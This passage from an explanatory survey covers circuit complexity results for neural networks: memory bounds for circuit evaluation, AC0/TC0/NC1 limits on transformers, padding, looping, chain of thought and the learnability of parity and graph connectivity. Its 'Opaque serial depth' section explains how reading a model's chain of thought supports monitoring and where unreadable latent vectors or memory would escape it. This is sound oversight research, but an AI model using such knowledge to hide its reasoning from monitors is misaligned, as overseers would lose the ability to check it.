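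Depth doesn't measure the memory that a particular circuit needs either. Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total gives a formula of depth 1,023 and requires holding only two numbers in memory at a time. A balanced formula for the same sum has depth 10 but requires holding 11. Both perform 1,023 additions, so they take the same time on one processor. This is consistent with Borodin's theorem, which gives an amount of memory that is always enough but not always necessary.

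Ito and colleagues want to vary size and depth separately to distinguish generalization over space from generalization over time. But if a network's accuracy falls on larger formulas of the same depth, that result alone would not show whether the cause is too little memory or the extra work and longer inputs that larger formulas involve.

In circuits that aren't formulas, several gates can use the same result, so values may have to stay in memory for a long time. In the 1970s, researchers showed that O(s/log s) memory is enough to evaluate a circuit of size s. Their methods included pebbling, which means choosing which values to keep and which to delete and recompute later. Williams notes in slides on the subject that pebbling cannot improve on this bound in general.

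Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved a much stronger result by a different method. A machine needs only √s memory, up to logarithmic factors, to evaluate any circuit of size s whose gates have bounded fan-in. His main theorem is that a Turing machine computation of T steps needs only O(√(T log T)) memory. He writes that researchers had apparently believed for decades that no such saving was possible. He doesn't know how to extend the theorem to all programs with direct access to memory, because the data can determine which location such a program reads. Circuits avoid this problem because their edges fix in advance which values each gate uses.

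Shalunov proves the result for circuits directly and improves the bound to O(√(s log s)). He lists the gates in topological order and cuts the list into about s/b blocks of b gates. Each block then acts as one large gate with a b-bit value. Copying a block for each use turns this coarser circuit into a tree of height about s/b. The machine works out parts of the tree as needed, without ever writing the whole tree down.

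The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores about b bits at each of s/b levels, or s bits in all, so it saves no memory. Shalunov and Williams both use a tree evaluation algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which reuses the same b bits of working memory at every level by adding new values to memory that already holds something else and subtracting them later. Each level needs only about log b bits of its own, so the total is about b + (s/b) log b bits. This is smallest when the two terms are about equal, at b = √(s log s).

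The algorithm's memory also grows with the number of blocks that feed each block. A block of b two-input gates could receive values from 2b different blocks, which would bring the total memory to about s to the power 2/3. To prevent this, Shalunov adds gates that pass values along unchanged and groups them into further blocks, so that each block takes its inputs from at most two others.

For a million gates, √(s log₂ s) is about 4,500, although the bound hides a constant factor. The memory doesn't include the description of the circuit, which the machine may read but not overwrite. The method also takes an impractical amount of time. Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, point out that the Cook–Mertz algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and they give a tree evaluation algorithm that does. Its running time is polynomial in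 the length of the tree's description, but a tree made from a circuit can be exponentially larger than the circuit.

*Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) reduces the free memory needed to evaluate a circuit of size s to O(√s), with a running time of 2 to the power O(√s). The algorithm also uses a much larger memory full of other data, which it must restore when it finishes. Nobody would evaluate a circuit this way in practice, but these results show that a circuit's size is not the amount of memory needed to evaluate it.

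### The cost of a circuit and the cost of its function

The adders' gate counts and depths describe particular circuits, while the minimum size and minimum depth of any circuit for addition are properties of the function. Gál and Jang point out that the same circuit does not necessarily achieve both minimums. For addition, Frandsen shows that carry-lookahead comes within a constant factor of both.

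Exact minimums are harder to find. The last carry of a 64-bit adder depends on all 128 input bits, so a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 127 gates. Its depth must be at least 7, because a gate at depth D can depend on at most 2ᴰ inputs. The smallest adder in the table above has 317 gates and the shallowest has a depth of 14, so we can't tell from these simple bounds whether smaller or shallower adders exist.

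For most functions, theorists know roughly how large the smallest circuit is. Frandsen presents Oleg Lupanov's proof that every function of n bits has a circuit of size O(2ⁿ/n). Nearly all functions need about that many gates, because there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions and far fewer small circuits. This counting argument doesn't identify any specific hard function. For functions that ordinary programs compute quickly, nobody has proved that circuits of unrestricted depth need more than some constant times n gates. Schnorr's bound for XOR, 3(n − 1) gates, is also linear in n. A target circuit's size is an upper limit on the number of gates its function needs, but we can rarely prove that the minimum is close to that limit.

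If the smallest circuit for a function has size s, every circuit for it has depth at least about log s, and a theorem by Paterson and Valiant shows that one exists with depth O(s/log s). Rao writes that nobody knows whether every function with a circuit of size s also has one of depth O(log s). Most researchers doubt it, because it would mean that any algorithm could run exponentially faster in parallel.

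Philip Spira proved in 1971 that every formula has an equivalent circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically with the formula's size. Frandsen's version of the proof splits off a part of the formula that contains between about one third and two thirds of the gates. The new circuit evaluates this part and, at the same time, evaluates the rest of the formula twice, once with a 0 in place of the part and once with a 1. It then selects the correct result, like the adder that computes a result for each possible carry. The same construction is repeated inside each piece. For a formula of 1,023 AND and OR gates, which can have a depth of 1,023, Frandsen's recurrence gives an equivalent circuit with a depth of at most 34. A network whose target circuit is a deep formula could therefore compute the right function in far fewer sequential steps than the formula's depth.

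In a circuit-evaluation task, the difference between a circuit and its function is more extreme. Any expression without variables, however long or deep, defines a constant function, which a circuit can compute with no operation gates. For example, ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) defines the constant 1. The difficulty is in computing a different function, which takes any expression up to a given length and returns its value. The size and depth of one expression measure how much computation it takes to evaluate that expression gate by gate, but a network may use another method.

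## Which circuits a neural network of fixed depth can carry out

A network that evaluates expressions has to accept expressions of many lengths, so theorists compare it with a circuit family rather than a single circuit.

### One circuit for each length

An adder for 64-bit numbers cannot add 65-bit numbers, so addition needs a different circuit for each length. In the ripple-carry family, each circuit is the previous one with another full adder on the left.

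The circuits in a family may also be unrelated to each other, so a family can decide a language that no program can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of numbering all Turing machines and accepting a string of N ones exactly when the Nth machine eventually halts. This language is unary, meaning that every accepted string repeats a single symbol. No program can decide it, since that would solve the halting problem. But for each N, the correct circuit is either the AND of all N input bits or a constant 0. A family of tiny circuits therefore decides the language, although no program can work out which circuit is correct for every length.

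Requiring the family to be uniform rules this out. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) requires a Turing machine that receives n ones and writes out the nth circuit using memory proportional to log n. The ripple-carry family easily meets this requirement because the machine only has to count columns. A uniform family can count as one algorithm because a single finite machine generates the circuits for every input length.

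If a network's width grows with the input, there is a different network for each input length, as with circuits, and the networks could have unrelated weights. Svete and colleagues therefore require a single program to generate the weights for every length. They also consider a stricter condition, under which one set of weights handles every length.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists group problems into classes by the circuit families that solve them. In the three classes that matter most for neural networks, circuit size can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

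| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with unlimited fan-in | Constant |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates with unlimited fan-in | Constant |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with fan-in two | At most a constant times log n |

A threshold gate is the simplified neuron described earlier, and its weights and threshold determine which function it computes.

| Gate | Weights | Threshold |
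|---|---|---|
| AND of n bits | All 1 | n |
| OR of n bits | All 1 | 1 |
| Majority of n bits, n odd | All 1 | (n + 1)/2 |
| NOT of one bit | −1 | 0 |

The bits 1, 1 and 0 sum to 2, which meets the thresholds for OR (1) and majority (2) but not AND (3). A ReLU network can compute any threshold gate whose weighted sum s and threshold θ are integers, because ReLU(s − θ + 1) − ReLU(s − θ) is 1 when s is at least θ and 0 otherwise.

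Addition is in AC0. In the notation used for carry-lookahead, a carry enters a column if some column to its right generates one and every column in between propagates it. Counting columns from 0 at the right, the carry into column 3 is

g2 OR (p2 AND g1) OR (p2 AND p1 AND g0).

With unlimited fan-in, each bracket is one AND gate and the OR is one gate. If the XOR of two bits also counts as one gate, the adder has depth 4 for any n. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes 2,016 of these AND gates, the largest with 64 inputs.

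Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that parity, the XOR of all n bits, is not in AC0. A circuit of depth 2, not counting NOT gates on the input bits, can compute parity by using a separate AND gate to recognize each input with an odd number of ones, but this takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates. Majority is not in AC0 either.

Threshold gates make both problems easy, and majority takes only one gate. For parity, *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical network with two layers and a number of hidden units proportional to n. One such network has n hidden gates, which test whether the input contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. The output gate gives them alternating weights of 1 and −1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the hidden gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0.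 The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the network outputs 1, which means the parity is odd.

NC1 contains TC0 because two-input gates can count in logarithmic depth. A row of full adders turns three binary numbers into two with the same total. The carries become the digits of the second number, so no adder in the row depends on another's output. Repeating this step reduces n numbers to two in about log n rounds. A lookahead adder then adds those two, and the circuit compares the sum with the threshold. Nobody knows whether NC1 contains any problem that TC0 does not.

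Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that formula evaluation is in NC1, so circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate a formula that is given as part of the input. Spira's construction gives a shallow circuit only for one formula that we know in advance.

The problem is also NC1-complete, which means that AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. An NC1 circuit of depth c log₂ n becomes a formula with at most about nᶜ gates if we copy every shared result. The AC0 circuit outputs this formula with the input bits in place of the variables.

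| Problem | In AC0? | In TC0? | In NC1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Formula evaluation | No | Unknown | Yes |

### Compiling a circuit into a network

A few units can compute each gate, so we can turn a circuit into a network by replacing each gate with such units and keeping the wiring. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove that this works for ReLU networks and list how many layers and parameters each kind of gate needs. For single bits, AND takes one layer and four nonzero parameters (weights and added constants), OR takes one layer and six, and XOR takes two layers and eight. If connections may skip layers, adding these up for the 64-bit adders described earlier gives the following totals.

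| 64-bit adder | Gates | Circuit depth | Network layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 317 | 127 | 128 | 1,902 |
| Lookahead, Frandsen's grouping | 488 | 22 | 24 | 2,700 |

The network's number of layers grows in proportion to the circuit's depth, and its number of parameters grows in proportion to the circuit's size. The network has a value for every gate of the target circuit, so it computes the right function by the specified steps.

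Their other main theorem covers every function on a digital computer. It uses a four-layer network that has a group of units for each possible input and stores the corresponding answer, so the network doesn't carry out the steps of the computation. Adding two 64-bit numbers would require 2¹²⁸ groups. The network would return the same sums as the compiled adders, but it wouldn't compute any carries.

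Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". This is true only for inputs of a fixed length and precision, and only if the network has the right weights and can be as large as the task requires. The network sizes they list are also upper limits. Their network for computing the majority of nine inputs has 59 layers, but one layer of two ReLU units is enough when the inputs are bits.

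A 2026 theorem by Kratsios and colleagues shows that if an arithmetic circuit over the real numbers approximates a function to within ε for inputs between −1 and 1, some neural network approximates it to within 2ε. The network's activation function must not be piecewise linear, which excludes ReLU. For a circuit of sums and products with depth Δ and at most k inputs per gate, the network's depth is at most a constant times Δ log k. The bound on the number of parameters grows with the product of the circuit's edge count, its depth and k, so it can rise faster than the gate count when a circuit is deep. Allowing gates that take a maximum adds a factor that includes k^Δ, which is over a million for two-input gates and a depth of 20, though this is a worst-case figure.

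These counts treat every parameter as an exact real number, which hides some of the cost. A network can multiply x and y if it can compute squares, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Two units that apply the exponential function can approximate a square as

x² ≈ (e^(hx) + e^(−hx) − 2)/h²

for small h. With h = 0.01 and x between −1 and 1, the error is below 0.00001. But the network has to multiply the units' outputs by 10,000, so an error of one millionth in a single exponential becomes an error of 0.01 in the square. Making h smaller improves the formula and makes the rounding problem worse, while the number of parameters stays the same.

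Kratsios and colleagues note that their bounds do not account for the number of bits in each value, the precision of the parameters, how strongly small errors grow, the movement of data through memory, or training time. The 2025 theorem does handle rounding and gives the weights one more degree of precision than the inputs. Neither theorem shows that training would find the weights.

Each theorem also starts from a single circuit. If the circuits in a family become deeper as n grows, so do the compiled networks. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore carry out only circuit families of constant depth in this way.

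### One pass of a transformer

A transformer with a fixed number of layers accepts inputs of many lengths, so we can ask which circuit families can simulate it. The answer depends on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. One pass through all the layers stays within AC0 if the number of bits is constant, and within TC0 if it is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) credits the TC0 result to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal.

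Most operations in a layer involve a few numbers at a time, and constant-depth circuits can carry them out at either precision. Attention also sums over all n positions, so the number of terms grows with the input, but threshold circuits can add n numbers of about log n bits each in constant depth. Each layer is therefore a constant-depth threshold circuit, and so is a stack of a fixed number of layers.

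At constant precision, the running total cannot hold a large count. In London and Kanade's model, the network rounds after each addition and caps the total at a maximum value. If the maximum is 3, adding up ones can only distinguish zero, one, two, and three or more. An AC0 circuit can test whether n bits contain three or more ones by taking the AND of every group of three bits and then the OR of the results, which needs about n³/6 gates. Sums that mix positive and negative numbers are also in AC0, though the proof is longer.

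Precision matters when a network computes the majority of 1,001 bits. If attention weights all the positions equally, it returns the fraction of ones, and the network must distinguish 500/1,001 from 501/1,001. These fractions differ by about 0.001, but numbers with six binary digits after the point are about 0.016 apart. Distinguishing every possible count of ones among n bits this way takes about log₂ n binary digits, which is about ten here.

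A wider network does not make up for low precision. Svete and colleagues prove that a constant-precision transformer of fixed depth stays within AC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. At logarithmic precision, increasing the width or precision does not take it beyond TC0.

Real models use a fixed number of bits, so the AC0 bound applies to them as n grows without limit. At practical lengths, the logarithmic-precision model may describe them better, since 16 bits can number 65,536 positions.

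### What the bounds mean for evaluating formulas

If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, as most complexity theorists expect, then no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can evaluate every formula correctly in one pass. Such a transformer would give a TC0 circuit family for formula evaluation. Putting the AC0 translation in front of that family would solve any problem in NC1 while keeping the depth constant, so TC0 would equal NC1.

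A fixed-depth transformer with constant precision cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. The expression ((a OR b) AND (NOT (a AND b))) computes the XOR of a and b and uses each of them twice. Nesting it in a balanced tree gives a formula for the parity of n bits in which the input bits appear about n² times in total, or 4,096 times for n = 64. If such a transformer could evaluate all of these formulas, parity would be in AC0, which is impossible.

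These results don't apply to inputs up to a fixed length. There are finitely many expressions of up to 1,000 tokens, so a lookup table of constant depth could handle them all, but it would be impractically large. A more practical network could have a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the maximum length, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. If gates have at most two inputs, limiting depth also limits length, so a formula of depth 10 contains at most 1,024 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a trained transformer fails on expressions of 200 tokens, and a transformer that succeeds on them doesn't contradict it.

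The theorem also allows high accuracy on long inputs, because one wrong answer at each large length satisfies it. He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can reach on random inputs. One of their tasks is to multiply n elements of the group A5, which consists of 60 rearrangements of five objects. They give the ceiling as 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, up to a term that vanishes as n grows. This problem is also NC1-complete, so the ceiling depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

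The experiment used small transformers, mostly with four layers, trained on sequences of 8 to 128 elements. Transformers that had to answer in one pass did well on short sequences but fell to the predicted ceiling on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer sequences before failing. This fits the theory, which gives no specific length at which a four-layer network must fail, and the experiment provides that length for these networks and this training method.

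### Adding size or depth

Adding blank tokens to a transformer's input, repeating its layers, or letting it write out intermediate steps gives it more computation without changing its weights.

Blank tokens, called padding or pause tokens, let a transformer of fixed depth carry out larger circuits. London and Kanade prove that with enough of them, constant-precision transformers compute everything in AC0 and logarithmic-precision transformers everything in TC0. They assign a blank token to each gate and each edge, and store the wiring in the positional encodings. Two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. The first copies the gates' values to the edge tokens, and the second gathers those values at the next gates and applies each gate's operation.

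Without padding, attention compares about n² pairs of positions in each layer, so the work in one pass can't exceed some fixed power of n, while AC0 allows circuits to grow as any power of n. For families without a uniformity condition, London and Kanade show that unpadded constant-precision transformers cannot compute some functions in AC0. Padding does not help with problems that need more sequential steps, because the network processes all tokens in parallel.

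A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so it becomes deeper without more weights. Svete and colleagues show that padded transformers with about log n repetitions correspond to circuits of depth proportional to log n. At constant precision these circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in, and at logarithmic precision they also have threshold gates. Both classes contain NC1, so either kind of transformer can evaluate formulas of every length.

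Their proof includes a looped transformer that takes a circuit as input and evaluates it. In each repetition, it finds the gates whose inputs are ready, computes them and passes on the results. The number of repetitions is proportional to the circuit's depth plus log n, where the log n term accounts for preparation. Ito and colleagues (2026) also use repeated layers in their transformer for evaluating formulas.

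Written reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, also increase depth. A language model produces one token per pass and reads it as part of the input to the next pass, so a chain of T tokens allows T passes in sequence. If the number of tokens grows as a power of n, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary programs solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n.

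| Transformer at logarithmic precision | Sequential depth | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | Constant | Some or all of TC0 |
| One pass with padding | Constant | All of TC0 and no others |
| Padding and about log n repetitions | Proportional to log n | All of NC1, and possibly more |
| A chain whose length is a power of n | One pass per token | All of P |

He and colleagues found that transformers that wrote down the running product after every group element were correct at every length tested. When the researchers erased this chain of products before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Erasing the chains of open reasoning models reduced their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. The best accuracy possible without a chain is unknown for those problems, so the drops show that the models relied on their chains, but not that a model trained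 to answer directly would do as badly.

A chain of thought carries out a wide, shallow circuit inefficiently because it produces one token at a time. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) compares it with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill in several at each step. In the paper's example, such a model evaluates an arithmetic expression in three steps by working on separate parts at once, while a chain of thought takes eleven. With about log n steps, these models can solve the same problems as a padded constant-precision transformer repeated about log n times.

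### Opaque serial depth

If a model has to write out long sequential computations in its chain of thought, people can monitor its reasoning by reading what it writes. The theorems above describe how much sequential computation a model can do without a chain of thought, but only as n grows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth to give a numerical limit for particular models.

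Opaque serial depth is measured between values in a computation that are treated as interpretable, such as the tokens a model reads and writes. It is the largest circuit depth needed to compute any of these values from earlier ones. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers with an operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum, or applies a simple function to one number. The definition uses the shallowest circuit whose size is at most a fixed power of the number of parameters. Nobody can find that circuit in general, but the depth of the network's own circuit can be calculated and gives an upper bound.

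A network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output has a circuit depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies, then adds four numbers in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. T is the number of tokens in the input and the output so far.

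| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Input length has little effect on the depth bound. For the largest model, going from 1,024 tokens to the maximum of 131,072 raises the bound from 11,522 to 11,662. A program that calculates the depth gives values 27 to 29 percent higher, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

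The same program gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth. But the two models also differ in other ways, such as their number of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

A depth of 11,662 does not mean 11,662 steps of reasoning, since adding up 4,096 products, a routine operation inside a large network, already has a depth of 13. The minimum depth could also be far below the bound, just as a deep formula can have a shallow equivalent. The bound is also too high to rule out much. The 64-bit ripple-carry adder has a depth of only 127, so a Gemma model might be able to carry out every step of that addition without writing anything down, though the bound doesn't show that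 any of them does.

The measure is more informative for comparing designs. In a transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers, processing T tokens, the bound grows as L(log T + log D). In a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each token, it grows as (L + T) log D, so length matters much more. Some proposed models feed vectors back into the network instead of written tokens. If people cannot interpret those vectors, 1,000 rounds make the bound about 1,000 times as large. If a model has a lasting memory that people cannot read, L, T and D give no bound, because the memory may hold the results of any number of earlier passes.

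All of these values depend on which parts of the computation count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no formal definition. They suggest testing a part by whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that part alone. If a model's written tokens failed this test, they would no longer divide the computation into short stretches, and the bound for an ordinary transformer would grow with the length of its chain of thought.

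## Which circuits training finds

A network with one hidden layer of n threshold gates can compute the parity of n bits, but gradient descent may not find the weights that do so. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the parity of five unknown bits among 128. Training failed completely when each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. With only the input distribution changed, so that each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, the same type of network learned the function perfectly.

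### Learning a circuit one layer at a time

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz explain the difference using tree-shaped circuits. These circuits combine their inputs in neighboring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one output remains. Each gate can apply any function of two bits. Their network has the same shape, with a small ReLU network in place of each gate. The wiring is therefore correct from the start, and training only has to find each gate's function.

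The algorithm trains the layer nearest the inputs first, then freezes it and trains the next. It has no correct values for the intermediate gates, so it trains each gate's small network to predict the circuit's final output. This can work for an OR gate if the final output is 1 more often when the OR is 1. The input patterns 01, 10 and 11 then all make a final output of 1 more likely, and 00 makes it less likely. The loss pushes the small network's output one way on those three patterns and the other way on 00, so the network learns to separate them as OR does.

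We can measure this relationship by writing each bit as 1 or −1 and averaging the product of the gate's value and the final output. This average is their correlation when 1 and −1 are equally common, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use it in all cases. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and that none is nearly constant. It also assumes that, for every input or gate that can affect the final output, the absolute value of this average exceeds the average of the final output by some margin. Under these assumptions, the algorithm very probably learns the function without error, and the time and number of examples it needs grow polynomially with the number of inputs and the inverse of the margin. The algorithm recovers every gate that can affect the final output, so the network computes the function by the specified steps.

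### Parity of four bits

The balanced circuit for four-bit parity is (a XOR b) XOR (c XOR d). Its first gate, a XOR b, equals the final output exactly when c and d are equal. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, this happens half the time, whatever a and b are.

| a XOR b | Inputs with final output 0 | Inputs with final output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation is zero, so the gate's value doesn't help predict the final output. Training pushes the small network toward the same constant on all four patterns of a and b, so the next layer receives no information.

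If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, c and d are equal with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the gate agrees with the final output 52 percent of the time. That is enough for the algorithm to learn from. The signal shrinks quickly as parities get longer. The size of the average for a single input bit falls from 0.008 in four-bit parity to 0.0016 in five-bit parity. For the biased five-bit task, the theorem would require hundreds of billions of examples, so it shows how the number of examples grows but doesn't give a practical estimate.

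Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that their algorithm learns the parity of log n bits for most distributions with independent inputs. They also show that for every tree of AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates, there is a distribution from which the algorithm recovers the circuit exactly. To generate an example, they choose the final output first and work backward, randomly picking inputs to each gate that give its required value. A network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many units to compute some of these circuits, so training can succeed on a deep network even when no shallow network of reasonable size can compute the function.

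The paper acknowledges that these distributions are artificial and offers one small piece of evidence from real data. A network given only a single 3 × 3 patch of each photograph had the correct label among its top five guesses 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing. So small parts of an image correlate with its label, but this doesn't show that the intermediate steps of a good image classifier also correlate with the label.

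### How general the difficulty is

Changing the network or the training schedule doesn't solve the uniform case if the method uses only average gradients with a little noise. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has learned a parity of almost the right bits still does no better than guessing. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a known result that the gradient's variance across possible targets is at most B/N, where B is a bound on the squared size of the network's gradients and N is the number of targets. For parities of 32 bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the gradient varies very little across targets, and tiny errors can hide the difference.

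Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) that, with limits on noise or memory, deep learning fails to learn the parity of k randomly chosen bits if k grows without bound as the input gets longer.

Parity is easy to learn when the method can compare individual examples instead of learning only from averages. Kim and Suzuki's version of the hardness result assumes that it can't, and that an adversary may choose the small errors in the gradient. Gaussian elimination compares examples by treating each one as a linear equation. It finds the right subset of d bits from a number of examples proportional to d, in about d³ steps. Kim and Suzuki note that neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can therefore also learn parity in polynomial time.

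### Supplying the intermediate steps

Training on the correct values of the intermediate gates removes the difficulty. Kim and Suzuki express the parity of k bits as a balanced tree of k − 1 XOR gates. A one-layer transformer outputs the gates' values in order, and the loss compares each value with the correct one. With teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier values during training instead of its own.

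When bits are written as 1 and −1, XOR is multiplication. If a gate computes m = ab, the product of m, a and b is always 1. The product of m with any other pair of earlier values averages close to 0 over many examples. These averages appear in the gradient, so the first update directs the gate's attention to a and b. Kim and Suzuki prove that one update is enough, given a suitable step size and somewhat more than d² examples. But a fixed part of their transformer already computes XOR by turning the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find which bits to combine.

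Without teacher forcing, an error in one gate carries over to every later gate. Their second theorem handles this with a filter that sets later values to zero until the earlier ones are informative. The model then learns one level of the tree per update, so 32 bits take five updates. The loss still uses the correct value of every gate.

They tested four training methods on 64-bit inputs with 100,000 examples. The table gives the results for the parity of 32 bits.

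| Values compared in the loss | Protection against earlier errors | Learned parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | None | No |
| Every gate | None | No |
| Every gate | Teacher forcing | Yes |
| Every gate | Filter | Yes |

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) had already proved a similar contrast for another kind of network. The number of updates grows polynomially with the input length when training includes intermediate labels, and exponentially when it doesn't. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favorable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits with a chain of thought, and a much weaker one without. It leaves as a conjecture the broader claim that a chain of thought is necessary for efficiently learning any function whose output depends jointly on many inputs.

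Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, can also teach a model intermediate steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning can teach transformers functions of a few bits, including parity. But a model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task made of a chain of parities, on which supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning fails because the chance of getting the whole chain right by luck is exponentially small.

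Intermediate labels also determine which circuit the network learns, because Kim and Suzuki's loss is low only if the model writes out the values of the particular tree they chose.

### Graph connectivity

Training on parity without intermediate labels finds nothing useful. On other tasks, training finds a shortcut that works on nearly all the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such task. The input is a graph, given as a matrix A with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. For each pair of nodes, the network must output whether any path connects them.

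Matrix multiplication solves the problem. Each entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks between two nodes, including walks that pause at a node, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k steps apart. In a chain of four nodes, the entry for the two ends is 0 in A² and 1 in A³. Computing matrix powers requires only addition and multiplication, so this algorithm is an arithmetic circuit.

Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the layer's input. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, two to score pairs of positions and one to combine their contents. The first layer can therefore turn A into A³, and the second can turn A³ into A⁹. A graph's diameter here is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. With suitable weights, L layers give correct answers for every graph of diameter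 up to 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

They also prove that if no weight is negative and the graphs have enough nodes, every L-layer model fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. Unlike the TC0 bound, this limit applies to a specific number of layers. In experiments that allowed negative weights, a two-layer model on 24-node graphs reached 99 percent accuracy only for pairs of nodes within 9 steps of each other, and a three-layer model on 64-node graphs did so only for pairs within 27 steps.

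A network can fail well within this limit. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, it almost always classified every pair of nodes correctly. But it got almost none entirely right when the graphs were two separate ten-node chains, which have diameter 9, or two separate cliques, which have diameter 1 because every node has an edge to every other. Neither more layers nor extensive tuning helped.

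The cause was a shortcut based on degree, the number of edges at a node. In a random graph, two high-degree nodes usually belong to the same large connected part, so a network can do well by predicting that they are connected. In the graph of two cliques, every node has the same degree, so a rule based only on degrees must give the same answer for the 90 connected pairs and the 100 unconnected ones.

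If the simplified model has no negative weights and treats all node labels alike, its weights split into a local part and a global part. The local part computes matrix powers. The global part sums information from all nodes, regardless of the edges between them, and produces products of degrees. The sizes of the two parts show how much the model relies on each method.

Which part grows depends on the training graphs. When two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, the local part outputs 0 for them regardless of its weights. Only the global part can reduce the loss on such pairs, so graphs that exceed this limit strengthen the global shortcut. When two nodes are not connected, the global part raises the loss by predicting a connection. In graphs within the limit, the local part can handle every connected pair, so training on these graphs weakens the global part. In a one-layer model,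 both parts grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, after which the local part's share increased and the global part's declined.

The proof assumes random graphs, a particular loss and nonnegative weights that already have this two-part form. It shows that gradient descent approaches points where the loss has no downhill direction, which need not be the best solutions. The global part is zero at such points if the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones.

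Ye and colleagues then trained only on graphs within the limit. In a one-layer model on eight-node graphs, the local part's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100 percent. A standard two-layer transformer trained on 20-node graphs of diameter at most 9 learned to handle the two chains and improved on the two cliques. Including a few larger graphs in training did no harm, and the simplified model still solved the chains perfectly when the local share was above roughly 90 percent. Excluding too many graphs hurt performance. A one-layer model can handle diameter 3, but one trained only on graphs of diameter at most 2 solved only the shorter test chains.

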